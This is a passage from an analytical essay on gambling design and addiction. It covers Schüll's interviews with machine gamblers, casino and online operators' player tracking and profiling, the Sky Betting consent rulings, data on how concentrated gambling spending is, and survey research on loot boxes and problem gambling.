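Schüll did not seek a random sample. White women aged 30 to 50 were the largest group, partly because she regularly attended women-only meetings. But her interviewees' circumstances varied widely. On one day in 2002, she interviewed a waitress who lived in a trailer park and played nickel machines, and a businessman who lived in a gated suburb and played dollar machines. They described playing in almost the same way, which Schüll attributes to the machines. Such similarities could also arise because people who attend Gamblers Anonymous hear one another's stories every week and may come to describe their own in the same terms.

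### Playing to keep playing

Mollie, a hotel reservations clerk, learned video poker on a handheld device after moving to Las Vegas in the 1980s. In video poker, the machine deals five cards, the player chooses which to keep, and the payout depends on the final hand. Mollie moved on to casino machines, which she played in short sessions at first. Later she spent whole pay cheques in two-day binges and cashed in her life insurance to keep playing.

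At first, winning excited her. By the time she spoke to Schüll, she understood her chances better but found it harder to stop, and she put any winnings back into the machine. She played "to stay in that machine zone where nothing else matters". She compared the zone to the eye of a storm, where she could see the machine clearly while the rest of the world spun around her. She said her gambling was about being trapped rather than about money or enjoyment.

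Mollie drew Schüll a map of her life as a loop of road with no exits. The road connected the hotel where she worked, a petrol station, a casino, a supermarket, the clinic that gave her medication for anxiety, and her Gamblers Anonymous meeting. She gambled at three of these six places. In the middle of the loop, she drew herself at a slot machine.

Mollie described continuing to play without enjoying it, but she was trying to stop when she told her story. Robert Hunter, a psychologist who treated gamblers in Las Vegas, told Schüll that his patients talked about numbness and escape, not excitement. Players in laboratory studies, by contrast, often reported positive feelings when absorbed in play. Years of play may reduce the pleasure while the urge remains, as incentive salience theory predicts. Alternatively, people who have lost a lot of money may remember their play as less pleasant than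 it was.

Some players found even a jackpot a nuisance. In an earlier article, *Digital Gambling* (2005), Schüll describes Sharon, a card dealer who would rather spend two hours losing a jackpot than cash it out. Cashing out meant leaving the zone to wait while the machine dropped her coins or an attendant came to pay her. In an interview on the podcast Against the Rules, *Natasha Schüll on the Antisocial Lure of Gambling* (2025), Schüll said that jackpots left gamblers disappointed and anxious because play stopped, loud music started and people looked at them. Smaller wins were welcome because they paid for more play without interrupting it.

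Sharon also said that the machine was one of the few places where she felt certain about anything. She would win or lose, and as long as she had money, she could continue. Her account fits poorly with the idea that unpredictable prizes are the main attraction, although Schüll cites Skinner's work on intermittent reward to explain why the machines are so effective. Perhaps the prizes attract people at first and the steady rhythm matters more later, a change that hour-long experiments cannot detect.

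### How designers kept play continuous

In the 1990s, the industry analyst Leslie Cummings urged casinos to cut "dead time" so that players would make more bets per hour. Cummings estimated that a player pulling a handle five times a minute would play 300 games an hour, but could play 600 by pressing a button. Experienced players reached 900. Neil Nicastro, president of the manufacturer WMS, pointed out that players could rest a hand on the button and never have to move it. Some machines still have levers, but Schüll says in 99% Invisible's *No Armed Bandit* that they mainly evoke the old mechanical machines and players soon switch to the buttons.

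Coins slowed play too. A trade magazine complained in 1985 that players took time to insert five or six nickels and sometimes dropped them, which cost the casino money. Bill acceptors solved this by converting a banknote into credits, and players could bet their winnings again without touching cash. A gambler named Julie told Schüll that a $20 bill lost its value once it was in the machine and became "like a token". Her comment helps explain how people can lose track of what they spend, but it doesn't show how much less they would have spent with coins.

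Designers also tried to keep players comfortable. One firm removed hard edges from its seats because they cut off circulation and made players' legs go numb. Another tilted its screens at 38 degrees so that players would not slouch and get tired. The manufacturer IGT gave its games an average of 400 sounds each, meant to encourage play without attracting notice.

Designers also moved from rare large prizes towards many small ones by letting players bet on more lines. Randy Adams of Anchor Gaming told Schüll that players think they are winning all the time when they are really "putting 25 in and winning 15 back". Nathan Leland of Silicon Gaming said that "positive reinforcement hides loss". In her 2013 article, Schüll supports this by saying that University of Waterloo researchers found that gamblers' brains do not distinguish these payouts from real wins. If she meant Dixon and Harrigan's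 2010 experiment, she overstated the finding, because they measured sweating and heart rate, not brain activity.

Schüll calls such machines "dribble-feed" games because they take money slowly and pay small wins along the way. The name describes how the loss feels, but the hourly cost can be much higher than on an older machine. A standard three-reel machine took a maximum bet of five nickels, while a nine-line game could take 45. At 600 spins an hour and a 90% return, the average loss would be $15 an hour on the first and $135 on the second. Schüll says that when casinos sent researchers to find out where their quarter players had gone, the researchers found them on nickel machines, betting more per spin than before.

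Some designers learned about the zone from their customers. Gardner Grout of Silicon Gaming told Schüll that the company had set out to make the most entertaining slot machines. It spent a lot of time on animated bonuses, but heavy players found that these interrupted their play, so the company shortened the animations and added background sounds that people could play over. It also made its video poker deal cards faster when the player sped up. The company arrived at these changes by seeing what its keenest customers would tolerate, without needing a theory of addiction. IGT's director of responsible gambling likewise said that the company's designers thought about beating competitors, not addiction.

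Game developers believed that choosing cards and bets gave players an illusion of control and kept them interested. But one player, Sharon, eventually stopped looking at her cards and only pressed the buttons while watching her credits rise and fall. Players in South Carolina jammed the play button down with a toothpick, and some Australian machines had a button that did the same thing. These players evidently no longer needed to make choices. Designers' comments are good evidence of their intentions, but they don't prove that any one feature made people play longer.

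### Person, machine or both

In 2010, the American Gaming Association, the casino industry's lobby group, published a paper arguing that the problem lay in individuals, not in the products they abused. Schüll rejects both this view and the view that machines cause addiction by themselves. She draws on the addiction researcher Howard Shaffer, who argues that addiction can develop when repeated use of something reliably produces a desirable change in how a person feels. Some people are more vulnerable than others, and some products produce the change faster and more reliably.

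Schüll does not think gamblers and designers are equally responsible. A gambler uses the machine to manage their own mood, while its designers influence the behaviour of people they never meet. In a 2025 interview, she called the relationship "asymmetric collusion". Both sides want play to continue, the gambler to zone out and the company to earn revenue.

Most people who gamble do not develop a serious problem. Schüll reports broad agreement that 1–2% of the general population meet the criteria for pathological gambling at any time, and that another 3–4% have less severe problems. Some estimates for regular gamblers reach 20%. Even at 20%, four in five regular gamblers do not have a problem, so differences between people must matter a great deal. Schüll's account allows for these differences but doesn't establish how much the person and the machine each contribute.

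Schüll also cites estimates that problem gamblers provide 30–60% of gambling revenue. These estimates show how much the industry depends on problem gamblers, but they are little evidence of what causes their gambling problems. Questionnaires identify problem gamblers partly by their heavy losses, so we would expect them to provide a large share of revenue even if their problems came entirely from their own vulnerabilities.

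Treatment figures may be weaker evidence against the machines than they appear, because machines also became much more popular. In the 1980s, the typical Gamblers Anonymous member bet on cards or sports, but by the mid-1990s most of those attending in Las Vegas played only machines. In 2000, over 90% of patients at Hunter's clinic were in treatment for video gambling. But the share of Las Vegas residents who preferred machines had also risen, from 30% in 1984 to 78% ten years later.

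If 78% of gamblers play mainly on machines and these gamblers make up 90% of patients, machine gamblers are about 2.5 times as likely as other gamblers to be in treatment. That difference is substantial, but much smaller than the nine-to-one ratio of machine gamblers to other gamblers among patients. The calculation is rough because the figures come from different years, and people prone to gambling problems may be more likely to choose machines.

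The psychiatrist Robert Breen found that regular players of video gambling machines became addicted in about one year, compared with three and a half years for other gamblers. This was true even of people who had regularly gambled in other ways without problems, which is hard to explain by a fixed vulnerability. But something else may have changed in their lives when they took up machines, such as a divorce or a move to a city with a casino nearby. The figures also describe only people who became addicted, so they don't show how likely addiction is.

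Many of Schüll's interviewees were trying to escape distress. Mollie had an anxiety disorder, and a gambler named Shelly said she could play when she was "totally numb and exhausted". Schüll says that waitresses, nurses and others in service jobs often wanted a break from people. This fits her theory well, because distress explains why they wanted relief, and a fast machine they could play alone provided it well. But without the machines, some of them might have turned to something equally harmful, such as alcohol, and we can't learn how many from interviews with people who did gamble.

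Machine gambling may also be ordinary leisure for most players. Schüll compares its repetitive flow to knitting, which people can enjoy for hours without going into debt. Her interviews lack a comparison group of people who play the same machines regularly but stick to a budget. If these players also enter the zone, absorption alone cannot explain addiction. They may well enter it, since a Canadian report she cites found that most regular players at times overspend or lose track of time or money.

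### Other gamblers and other screens

Earlier fieldworkers found different motives in other forms of gambling. The sociologist Erving Goffman worked as a blackjack dealer in Las Vegas and wrote in 1967 that gambling let people show courage and composure under pressure. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz described betting on Balinese cockfights as a contest for prestige. Both dismissed slot machines as hardly worth studying. Schüll's machine gamblers mostly wanted to avoid other people, and one put upturned coin cups on the neighbouring machines so nobody would sit there.

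The contrast suggests that different games satisfy players in different ways, but these studies also differ in their period, setting and participants. Gambling researchers often distinguish "action" gamblers, typically men, from "escape" gamblers, typically women. Schüll thinks the difference is mainly cultural. In the 2025 interview, she said that machines popular with 60-year-old women in the United States attracted men in their twenties in Russia. She gave no figures, and her example doesn't show whether both groups experienced the same zone.

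In recent interviews, Schüll has applied her ideas to phones. In 2025, she listed four warning signs for an app: constant access, solitary use, no natural end and unpredictable rewards. Michigan Public's *The surprising origin of 4 features that superglue kids* (2026) lists solitude, bottomlessness, speed and teasing. Jonathan Morrow, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist, explains teasing by saying that apps detect what users want and then keep showing them something close to it. Schüll sometimes has her students at New York University use the features to rate how harmful a website or app is.

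The list of features is useful for describing an app, but it is not a tested measure of harm. Schüll says that industry research shows faster machines make people gamble for longer, but the observations in Australian venues found no significant difference in playing time. She also says that banking and diabetes apps share features with gambling apps, so the features cannot be enough to cause compulsive use. Sharon's session ended when she ran out of money, whereas someone scrolling through a free feed can continue without paying.

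## Account records of player tracking and spending

Schüll's interviews describe heavy gambling in detail but can't show how common it is, and survey respondents misremember what they spend. Forrest and McHale (2024), in *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, cite a test of 514 customers of an Australian betting site. When asked how much they had won or lost there in the past 30 days, only 4.1% came within 10% of the figure in their accounts. Loyalty cards and online accounts record play as it happens, so gambling companies don't have to rely on customers' memories. The companies use these records to sell more gambling and to look for customers in trouble.

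### Loyalty cards at Harrah's

A player puts a loyalty card into the machine before starting. The casino's computers can then log each bet, the speed of play, the breaks and the result, and link them to a name and address. In return, the player earns points towards meals, hotel rooms or free play.

Harrah's, an American casino company, built its marketing around such a card after it hired Gary Loveman, a Harvard business professor, in 1998. Loveman wrote in Harvard Business Review in 2003 that 26% of the company's customers generated 82% of its revenue. Most of that 26% were middle-aged and older people, such as former teachers and machinists, who had time and some money to spare and enjoyed slot machines. They were not the high rollers whom other casinos pursued.

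Harrah's ranked customers by what it expected them to lose in future, since a good customer may happen to win on any given night. A simple version of the calculation multiplies a customer's expected loss per hour by the hours they play in a year, and then allows for future years:

Expected lifetime loss = expected loss per year ÷ (1 − chance of returning each year)

A customer who bets $1 a spin at an 8% house edge, and plays 600 spins an hour for eight hours a year, loses an average of $384 a year. If the chance that the customer returns the next year is always 80%, the expected lifetime loss is $1,920. If it is 90%, the expected loss is $3,840. That increase is worth as much to the casino as doubling the hours played each year, which explains why companies put so much effort into "win-back" offers for customers who have stopped coming.

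The card also let Harrah's test its offers. Harrah's offered one group of frequent slot players a package worth $125 (a free room, two steak dinners and $30 in chips) and offered a similar group $60 in chips. Loveman reported that the cheaper offer led to far more gambling. A casino can evidently learn by trial and error what brings people back to the machines. But the result doesn't show that the players enjoyed their visits any less, since free chips appeal to people who like gambling.

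In *Addiction by Design*, Schüll describes how Harrah's used the records during play. Software estimated how much each player could lose before the visit became unpleasant enough to put them off returning. When a player got close to this "pain point", the casino sent an employee called a "luck ambassador" with a small gift, such as a meal voucher. The gift was an unpredictable reward after a run of losses, though it came from the casino and not from the machine. It is unclear whether such gifts prolonged play, because a free meal also takes the player away from the machine.

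The biggest customers often get a VIP host, an employee who knows them personally and arranges bonuses and hospitality. Forrest and McHale report that Britain's Gambling Commission has introduced rules to deter operators from using VIP status as an incentive for their heaviest customers.

### Profiling at Sky Betting

Online gamblers must have an account to play, so operators can track them without a card. The British operators that supplied Forrest and McHale's data listed every sports bet separately. For slots and other casino games, they gave totals for each 15-minute period, since a fast player can make dozens of bets a minute. The records also included customers' use of safer-gambling tools and any contact the operator made with them about safer gambling.

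Much of what the public knows about how operators use such records for marketing comes from a dispute between Sky Betting and Gaming, a large British operator, and a recovering gambling addict whom the courts call RTM. He lost more than £45,000 with the company over almost ten years, according to his lawyer, quoted in Insurance Journal (2025). He learned that he had been profiled by using his legal right to request the data companies held on him.

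The campaign group Clean Up Gambling also commissioned an investigation of the company's data. Christl carried it out with AWO, the legal firm that represented RTM, and reported it in *Digital Profiling in the Online Gambling Industry* (2022). Private Internet Access' *Gambling with Our Privacy* quotes the report's description of the profiles, which included a customer's predicted value, the estimated share of their betting that went to competitors, and how easily promotions might influence them. The profiles also included recommended actions such as "win back", "grow" and "cross-sell product".

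Christl worked for a campaign, but the evidence in the court case was similar to his. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* reports that Sky Betting held around 500 constantly updated data points on each customer and used them to build "propensity models", which predict what a customer is likely to do next. One model predicted whether people who bet on sport outside matches would also bet during them, so that the marketing team could encourage those most likely to respond. Another predicted which bingo players would try side games. Others identified customers with "abnormally high activity" on a product so that the company could improve its offers to them.

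Sky Betting's models labelled RTM a high-value customer. According to Computer Weekly's *High Court*, the company also had a system for suppressing marketing to people at risk, but it never rated his risk high enough to suppress it. The judge found that the system's financial triggers were set too high for someone on his modest income to reach, even when he was gambling all the money he could get.

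A model that predicts spending will tend to pick out compulsive gamblers along with enthusiasts, even if no one intends it to. Sky Betting's witnesses accepted that some of its most commercially attractive customers might also be among the most at risk. Britain's data regulator reprimanded the company in September 2024 for sharing customers' data through advertising cookies without their consent, but found no evidence that it had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers.

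The disclosures mostly concern 2017 to 2019, and Sky Betting says it has since made significant changes. Some operators also make poor use of their data. OtherLevels, which sells automated, personalized betting messages, cites a study in which researchers repeatedly revealed their betting preferences to operators, who kept sending them generic promotions, often about star players the researchers had never backed. OtherLevels has an obvious interest in describing other companies' messages as crude, but the study is a reason not to assume that 500 data points make marketing irresistible.

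In Gambling Commission research, customers said even simple offers led them to make riskier bets than they would otherwise have considered, because a free bet felt like a chance to win with little of their own money. Some played online casino games at unusual times because they thought an offer improved their chances. These are customers' own explanations, and some of them may have gambled just as much without the offers.

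### The rulings on consent

On 23 January 2025, the High Court ruled that Sky Betting had acted unlawfully over about two years because RTM had not validly consented to its cookies, profiling and direct marketing. He had clicked the buttons that indicated consent, but the judge held that his addiction had impaired his ability to choose, so his consent was not free enough to be valid.

The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling on 21 April 2026 in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor*. It held that a company must prove that the customer signified agreement by some action, typically ticking a box, and that the agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The company does not have to prove what was in the customer's mind. Otherwise, the court reasoned, no business, including one selling alcohol, could be sure of obeying the law, because any customer might have a hidden addiction.

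The court also noted, as a factual correction, that Sky Betting had built the profiles behind its direct marketing mainly from customers' transactions. The company had used cookies to personalize advertisements on other websites, a practice RTM had not complained about. Because an operator records transactions anyway, a customer who refuses cookies can still be profiled.

RTM can still argue that the company used his data unfairly. The Court of Appeal suggested that it might be unfair to process someone's data while knowing, or having reason to know, that a condition had compromised their ability to choose. The UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) records that on 28 September 2026 the court gave him permission to appeal on some points. His appeal raised the question of whether consent has a subjective element.

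The High Court judge accepted that RTM wanted the marketing and perhaps even craved it. That sounds like "wanting" in the psychological sense, and RTM told the court that he had recognized his gambling as harmful at the time. But no court has decided whether the messages made him gamble more, because the High Court postponed the question of compensation. His records alone can't show whether they did. Sky Betting sent him offers because he gambled heavily, and the offers may have made him gamble more. To separate the two effects, an operator would have to withhold marketing from a random group of customers and compare their losses with those of other customers. A company with millions of accounts could do this easily, but Forrest and McHale note that operators seldom share their data with outsiders.

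### Using the same records to detect harm

An operator can also search its records for signs of harm. In research published by GambleAware (2017), a British charity, analysts matched the survey answers of about 10,000 online gamblers to their accounts. They calculated more than 200 measures of how each person played, reduced these to 22 markers, and combined the markers into a risk score. They concluded that operators could already detect problem gamblers accurately with the data they held. In later work for GambleAware, people with higher and more erratic stakes were more likely to score highly on a problem gambling questionnaire.

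DataIQ's *Sky Betting & Gaming bets on data science to spot problem gamblers* describes how the company's data scientists trained models to recognize customers who needed help, partly to guide the marketing team. The company therefore had some models for finding customers to sell to and others for finding customers to protect. RTM's experience shows that how the company treats a customer depends on where it sets its thresholds.

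Setting them is difficult because problem gamblers are rare. Suppose a company has 10,000 customers, 200 of them with gambling problems, and a model that flags 80% of those 200 and 10% of the others. It will flag 160 problem gamblers and 980 other people, so only 14% of those flagged will have gambling problems. This matters a great deal if the company closes accounts or demands bank statements, but hardly at all if it just sends a message about spending.

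There is good evidence that contacting heavy spenders can reduce their gambling. In a randomized trial published in 2019, Jakob Jonsson and colleagues worked with Norway's state gambling company to study about 3,000 of its biggest-spending customers. They assigned a third to get a phone call about their spending, a third to get a letter, and the rest to get no contact, then measured expected loss.

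| Contact | Change in expected loss after 12 weeks | Change after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Phone call | −29% | −30% |
| Letter | −15% | −13% |
| None | −3% | −7% |

The phone call did roughly the opposite of what a VIP host does, and its effect lasted. Some of those customers may have moved their gambling to foreign websites, which the company's records would not include, so the true reduction could be smaller. The trial selected people by how much they spent, whether or not they had a gambling problem.

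Sky Betting and bet365 took part in two randomized trials for GambleAware that aimed to get at-risk customers to use tools such as spending limits. The trials measured uptake, which is a weaker outcome than losses because people can set a limit well above what they usually lose.

### How concentrated gambling spending is

Forrest and McHale studied the largest set of online gambling accounts yet opened to researchers. Seven British operators supplied records of 139,152 accounts for the year to June 2019. Together they had 85.5% of the country's online betting market and 37.5% of its online market for slots, casino games and bingo. Because very frequent gamblers are few, the researchers included extra accounts belonging to them, then weighted the results to represent all 10.23 million customers.

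Measuring the share of revenue from the biggest customers is awkward because some gamblers win. If four customers lose £100, £20, £10 and nothing, and a fifth wins £40, the company keeps £90, so its biggest loser supplied 111% of its revenue. About 10% of the British accounts finished the year ahead. To avoid impossible percentages, Forrest and McHale ranked customers by how much they staked and then calculated each group's share of the operators' revenue.

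| Product | Revenue from top 1% | Revenue from top 5% | Revenue from top 20% | Yearly stakes needed to enter the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All online gambling | 37.4% | 66.9% | 89.2% | £70,176 |
| Slots | 40.7% | 69.9% | 90.4% | £89,408 |
| Virtual casino games | 59.8% | 81.7% | 93.7% | £65,743 |
| Live casino games | 43.7% | 73.8% | 91.6% | £72,865 |
| Horse and dog racing | 52.3% | 77.7% | 91.0% | £20,060 |
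| Sports betting | 34.9% | 64.8% | 87.8% | £19,629 |
| Bingo | 34.2% | 61.4% | 82.8% | £3,399 |

The stakes look enormous because they include winnings that players bet again. Operators kept 4.2% of the stakes on slots, casino games and bingo, so someone who staked £70,000 would typically lose about £2,900. Forrest and McHale's figures imply that customers lost an average of £275 over the year. The bottom half lost less than £3 each, and the top 1% lost about £10,300 each. The median British household had £29,400 of disposable income that year.

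Many ordinary businesses also depend on their best customers. Forrest and McHale cite a study of 339 American companies in which the top 20% of customers provided an average of 67% of sales. *Lottery Spending* puts the figure for American lottery players at 73%, and cites research in which the top 20% of cannabis users in Colorado accounted for about 65% of demand. Online gambling is more concentrated than any of these, at 89%, but that figure is less striking when compared with the companies' 67%.

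The share of revenue that comes from the top players also depends on the length of the period studied. In a Canadian online casino that Forrest and McHale discuss, the top 20% of players provided about 80% of revenue in one month but 91.8% over a year. Over a month, an occasional player can look much like a regular one.

Spending was less concentrated in Norway than on the British betting and casino sites. Rossow, Kesaite and colleagues (2024), in *Concentration of gambling spending by product type*, used 2019 account records from the state gambling company and found that the 1% of customers with the biggest losses accounted for 17.9% of all losses. Norway capped losses at 20,000 kroner a month (about €1,700), which may have reduced the top group's share. The company also had a very different mix of customers from the British sites, as nine in ten of its losing customers played its main lottery.

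Concentration is a poor guide to which products are harmful, as three of the Norwegian games illustrate.

| Game | Losses from top 10% of players | Average yearly loss (kroner) | Median yearly loss (kroner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotto, a weekly lottery | 40.7% | 1,173 | 856 |
| Belago, a machine in bingo halls | 41.3% | 8,153 | 3,077 |
| Bingoria, online bingo-style games | 86.9% | 1,154 | 66 |

Losses on Belago were no more concentrated than on the lottery, but players lost seven times as much on average. Belago's own, lower loss limits stopped the heaviest players from losing far more than the rest. Bingoria had by far the most concentrated losses, largely because most people who tried it spent almost nothing. Low concentration doesn't rule out harm, because if every customer lost £200 a week, losses would be perfectly equal but many customers would be in trouble.

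### How much comes from problem gamblers

The share of revenue that comes from problem gamblers depends on how many there are and how much more they spend than other people. If *p* is the proportion of adults who are problem gamblers, and each spends *k* times as much as the average for everyone else, then:

Share of spending = *pk* ÷ (*pk* + 1 − *p*)

If 2% of adults are problem gamblers and each spends 25 times as much as any other adult, problem gamblers account for about 34% of all spending. In a group of 100 adults, the two problem gamblers would spend 50 units and the other 98 would spend one unit each, for a total of 148.

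| Problem gamblers | Spending 10 times as much | Spending 25 times as much | Spending 50 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of adults | 9% | 20% | 34% |
| 2% of adults | 17% | 34% | 51% |
| 3% of adults | 24% | 44% | 61% |

Small changes in either number change the answer a lot, and researchers usually have to take both numbers from surveys. The middle of the table is close to a 1999 estimate for Australia. The Productivity Commission, a government research body, estimated that problem gamblers made up 2.1% of adults and accounted for about a third of gambling spending. In 2010, it estimated that they accounted for around 40% of spending on gaming machines.

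The figure from a Finnish survey is much lower. *Gambling consumption and harm*, a review of the research, reports that problem gamblers made up 2.8% of those surveyed and accounted for 18.8% of spending, about eight times as much per person as the others. The Australian figure of 40% covers only machines, while the Finnish one covers all gambling, including lotteries that many people play for small sums.

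*Gambling spending and its concentration on problem gambling* (2019), by Fiedler and colleagues, analysed surveys from France, Germany and Québec. According to Forrest and McHale, the Gini coefficient for spending, which runs from 0 if everyone spends the same to 1 if one person spends everything, exceeded 0.8 in all three places. Fiedler and colleagues put the figure for ordinary goods at about 0.6. Spending was most unequal for poker in France and for gambling machines in Québec, and least unequal for lotteries in both. But the surveys don't show which country's gamblers spend most unequally, because the French questionnaire asked what people usually spent in a session, ignoring winnings, while the German one asked for a year's net spending.

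The British accounts measure spending far more accurately than any of these surveys, but they don't identify problem gamblers, so the 37.4% of revenue from the top 1% is not a measure of addiction. In the Finnish survey, the 4.2% of gamblers who spent the most accounted for half of all spending, but only 29% of this group were problem gamblers, and more than half of all problem gamblers were outside it.

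Big spenders may be rich, or may enjoy gambling more than anything else they could buy. Forrest and McHale cite Australian research in which only 7–12% of people who exceeded suggested safe limits experienced harm. But people with little money can get into serious trouble without losing enough to stand out. RTM lost an average of about £4,500 a year, less than half the average for the top 1% of British accounts.

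Bank records help because they can show deposits to several gambling companies. *Gambling among indebted individuals* used them to study Finnish gamblers with debts and found that the top 5% lost an average of €77,422 in a year and accounted for 53.9% of all losses. Most of these people probably could not afford to lose that much. But the sample included only people already in debt, so the results are little help in estimating how many heavy gamblers in general are struggling.

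The British figures may also be out of date. Forrest and McHale report that large operators later had 8% fewer customers losing more than £500 a month. One operator said high spenders' share of its income had fallen from 19% to 5% in three years, though it did not define a high spender. The operators' total revenue fell by about 16% even though they had more active customers, a pattern we would expect if they had turned away some of the heaviest gamblers.

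### Spending and time in games and apps

Most players of free video games never pay, so companies rely on the minority who do. In 2021, James Close and colleagues combined five surveys covering 7,767 players and estimated that the top 5% of loot-box buyers supplied about half of loot-box revenue. Spending was more concentrated in British online gambling, where the top 5% supplied two-thirds, although the surveys relied on players' memories and the British figure did not. Players with gambling problems provided a disproportionate share of the loot-box money, but rich players did not. Wealth therefore seems a poor explanation for heavy spending, though some of the biggest buyers may still be enthusiasts content with what they spend.

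Activity on social platforms can be just as lopsided without any payment. The Pew Research Center found in 2019 that the most active 10% of adult Twitter users in the United States wrote 80% of all tweets by U.S. adults. But this figure doesn't measure how much people read their feeds or how long they spent on the app.

Time spent on an app can't be as concentrated among a few users as money can, because a day has only 24 hours. The top 1% of British gamblers accounted for 37.4% of revenue. If people use an app for an average of one hour a day, the top 1% of users would each have to use it for more than 37 hours a day to account for the same share of total time. At ten hours a day, they would account for only 10%. A company that earns money from advertising therefore can't depend on a tiny group of users as heavily as a casino can, unless advertisers pay far more for each hour of those users'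 time.

Therefore, even if an app's heaviest users account for only a small share of the total time spent on it, that is no evidence that they are fine. Ten hours a day would crowd out work or sleep for most people, however little it added to the company's total. Records of failed attempts to cut down would be better evidence of compulsion than hours. For example, a user might set a daily limit and override it every night, or delete the app each Sunday and reinstall it on Monday.

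## Surveys and spending studies of loot boxes

Many loot boxes cost real money, so researchers can compare them with gambling more directly than they can compare a free feed. Since 2018, researchers have mostly done this by asking players how much they spend on loot boxes and whether they have gambling problems.

### What a player pays for

A player buys a loot box, often with a virtual currency that itself costs real money, and opens it to find a random item such as a costume or a weapon. Each item has a drop rate, the chance that a single box contains it. *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* sells sealed weapon cases. *Beyond loot boxes* explains that a case may hold something rare and valuable or something common and worthless. Zendle (2019) points out in *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* that the game reveals the prize on a spinning reel.

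Suppose a player wants an item with a drop rate of 1%, and each box costs £2.

Average number of boxes needed = 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100, which cost £200

Chance of still lacking the item after 100 boxes = 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%

Half of players would get the item within 69 boxes, but about one in 20 would still lack it after spending £600 on 300 boxes.

Duplicates make completing a collection expensive. If each box holds one of ten equally likely costumes, the first box always contains a new one. Once a player has nine, each box has a 90% chance of containing a duplicate, so getting the last costume takes ten more boxes on average. The full set takes about 29 boxes on average.

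Some games guarantee a rare item after a set number of failures. The table shows how a guarantee at the 100th box changes the chances for a player trying to get the 1% item.

| Boxes already opened without success | Average further boxes, no guarantee | Average further boxes, with guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 63.4 |
| 50 | 100 | 39.5 |
| 80 | 100 | 18.2 |
| 99 | 100 | 1 |

Loot boxes without a guarantee give out items on a random ratio, like a slot machine. A guarantee caps the number of boxes a player must open to get the item, as on a variable ratio, so a player who thinks a win is getting closer is right. This makes the item cheaper on average, but it also gives a player who has opened 80 boxes a sound reason to buy another.

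The ESRB, the American games industry's ratings board, has compared loot boxes to baseball cards because the buyer always gets something. Garea, Drummond and colleagues reply in *Meta-Analysis of the Relationship between Problem Gambling, Excessive Gaming and Loot Box* that more than 90% of people who sell their loot-box items online get back less than the box cost. For those sellers, the box was much like a loss disguised as a win. Many items can't be sold, so their owners have no payout to compare with the price.

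In laboratory work cited by Garea and colleagues, Larche and colleagues found that rarer items aroused players more and gave them a stronger urge to open more boxes. However, the scratch-card experiments on near-misses showed that a stronger urge does not necessarily lead to a purchase. In GambleAware's interviews, regular buyers generally found it more exciting to win an item from a box than to buy it from the game's shop. This excitement suggests that randomness can increase liking as well as wanting. Some also bought boxes for fear of missing out.

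### The link with problem gambling

For *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, Zendle and Cairns (2018) surveyed 7,422 adult gamers recruited on Reddit. Problem gamblers typically spent between $20 and $40 a month on loot boxes, compared with $1 to $10 for people without gambling problems. The severity of people's gambling problems accounted for 5.4% of the variation in loot-box spending (η² = 0.054) but only 0.4% of the variation in spending on other items in games, so a general tendency to spend more in games doesn't fully explain the difference.

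The recruitment message had told people that the survey was about loot boxes and gambling, which might have attracted players with strong views or affected their answers. *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling* (Zendle and Cairns, 2019) repeated the survey with 1,172 gamers who did not know its purpose and found a link almost as strong (η² = 0.051). *Adolescents and loot boxes* (Zendle, Meyer and Over, 2019) surveyed 1,155 gamers aged 16 to 18 and found a stronger link (η² = 0.120).

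Garea and colleagues pooled 15 studies with 16,229 participants and found an average correlation of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.38), which accounts for about 7% of the variation. Results varied widely between studies, so the average only roughly predicts what any one survey will find. *Loot boxes, problem gambling and problem video gaming* (2021), another review, reports an average of 0.27, but the two reviews probably share many surveys.

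One exception is *Internet Gaming Disorder, Problem Gambling Symptoms and Mental Health in Spanish Adolescents* (2026), which reports the opposite pattern to Zendle and Cairns's. Buying things in games was associated with gambling symptoms, but opening loot boxes was not after the researchers adjusted for other factors. However, they asked only whether the teenagers opened loot boxes, so they couldn't distinguish someone who had opened one from someone who had opened hundreds.

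Part of the link could also come from the questionnaires. In the standard one, people report whether they have bet more than they could afford to lose or borrowed money to gamble. In surveys of young gamers by the Gambling Health Alliance, a campaign group, 91% agreed that buying a loot box is a form of gambling. A player who thinks so might report loot-box debts as gambling debts, in which case the survey would partly be comparing loot-box spending with itself.

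Spending also doesn't show whether players are unhappy. Etchells, Morgan and Quintana (2022), in *Loot box spending is associated with problem gambling but not mental wellbeing*, surveyed 2,728 players and found no link between spending and wellbeing. But *Exploring the relationships between psychological variables and loot box engagement, part 1* describes a survey of 1,495 buyers in which "risky" loot-box use was associated with lower wellbeing and more distress. Measures of risky use include questions about experiences such as feeling compelled to open another box, so they reflect compulsion more directly than spending does. Three-quarters of those in GHA's surveys thought buying loot boxes was bad for their health, and they mentioned addiction, regret and anger. GHA recruited at least some of them through social media, so they may not be typical.

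### Which comes first

Loot boxes might lead people to gamble by getting them used to paying for random prizes. People with gambling problems might instead be drawn to loot boxes as one more way to gamble. Or some trait, such as impulsivity, might make the same people prone to both. Garea and colleagues argue that regulators should be concerned in all three cases, since vulnerable people overspend. But removing loot boxes would prevent people from becoming gamblers only if the first explanation is right.

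Brooks and Clark (2022), in *The gamblers of the future?*, followed 415 young adults who did not gamble and 221 who did. Among the non-gamblers, those who spent more on loot boxes were more likely to be gambling six months later. Spending on items that players could choose directly did not predict this. There was also some evidence of a link in the other direction. Among people who had never used loot boxes, those who held mistaken beliefs about gambling later spent more on loot boxes.

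The attempt to repeat this result was too small to be conclusive. Palmer, Brooks and Clark (2025), in *A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes*, followed only 54 non-gamblers in British Columbia, seven of whom started gambling. Loot-box spending did not significantly predict who started, though it did predict how much people later spent on gambling. A second analysis, which used the earlier study's results as its starting point, did support the link. In that analysis, the odds of starting to gamble rose by 27% for each doubling of loot-box spending, so one doubling would raise a 12% chance of starting to about 15%. But this analysis combines the old evidence with the new, so it is not an independent confirmation.

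"Starting" to gamble is also imprecise, because both studies classified people by whether they currently gambled. Of the 83 non-gamblers who entered the Canadian study, 35 had gambled before, so some of the seven may have been returning to gambling.

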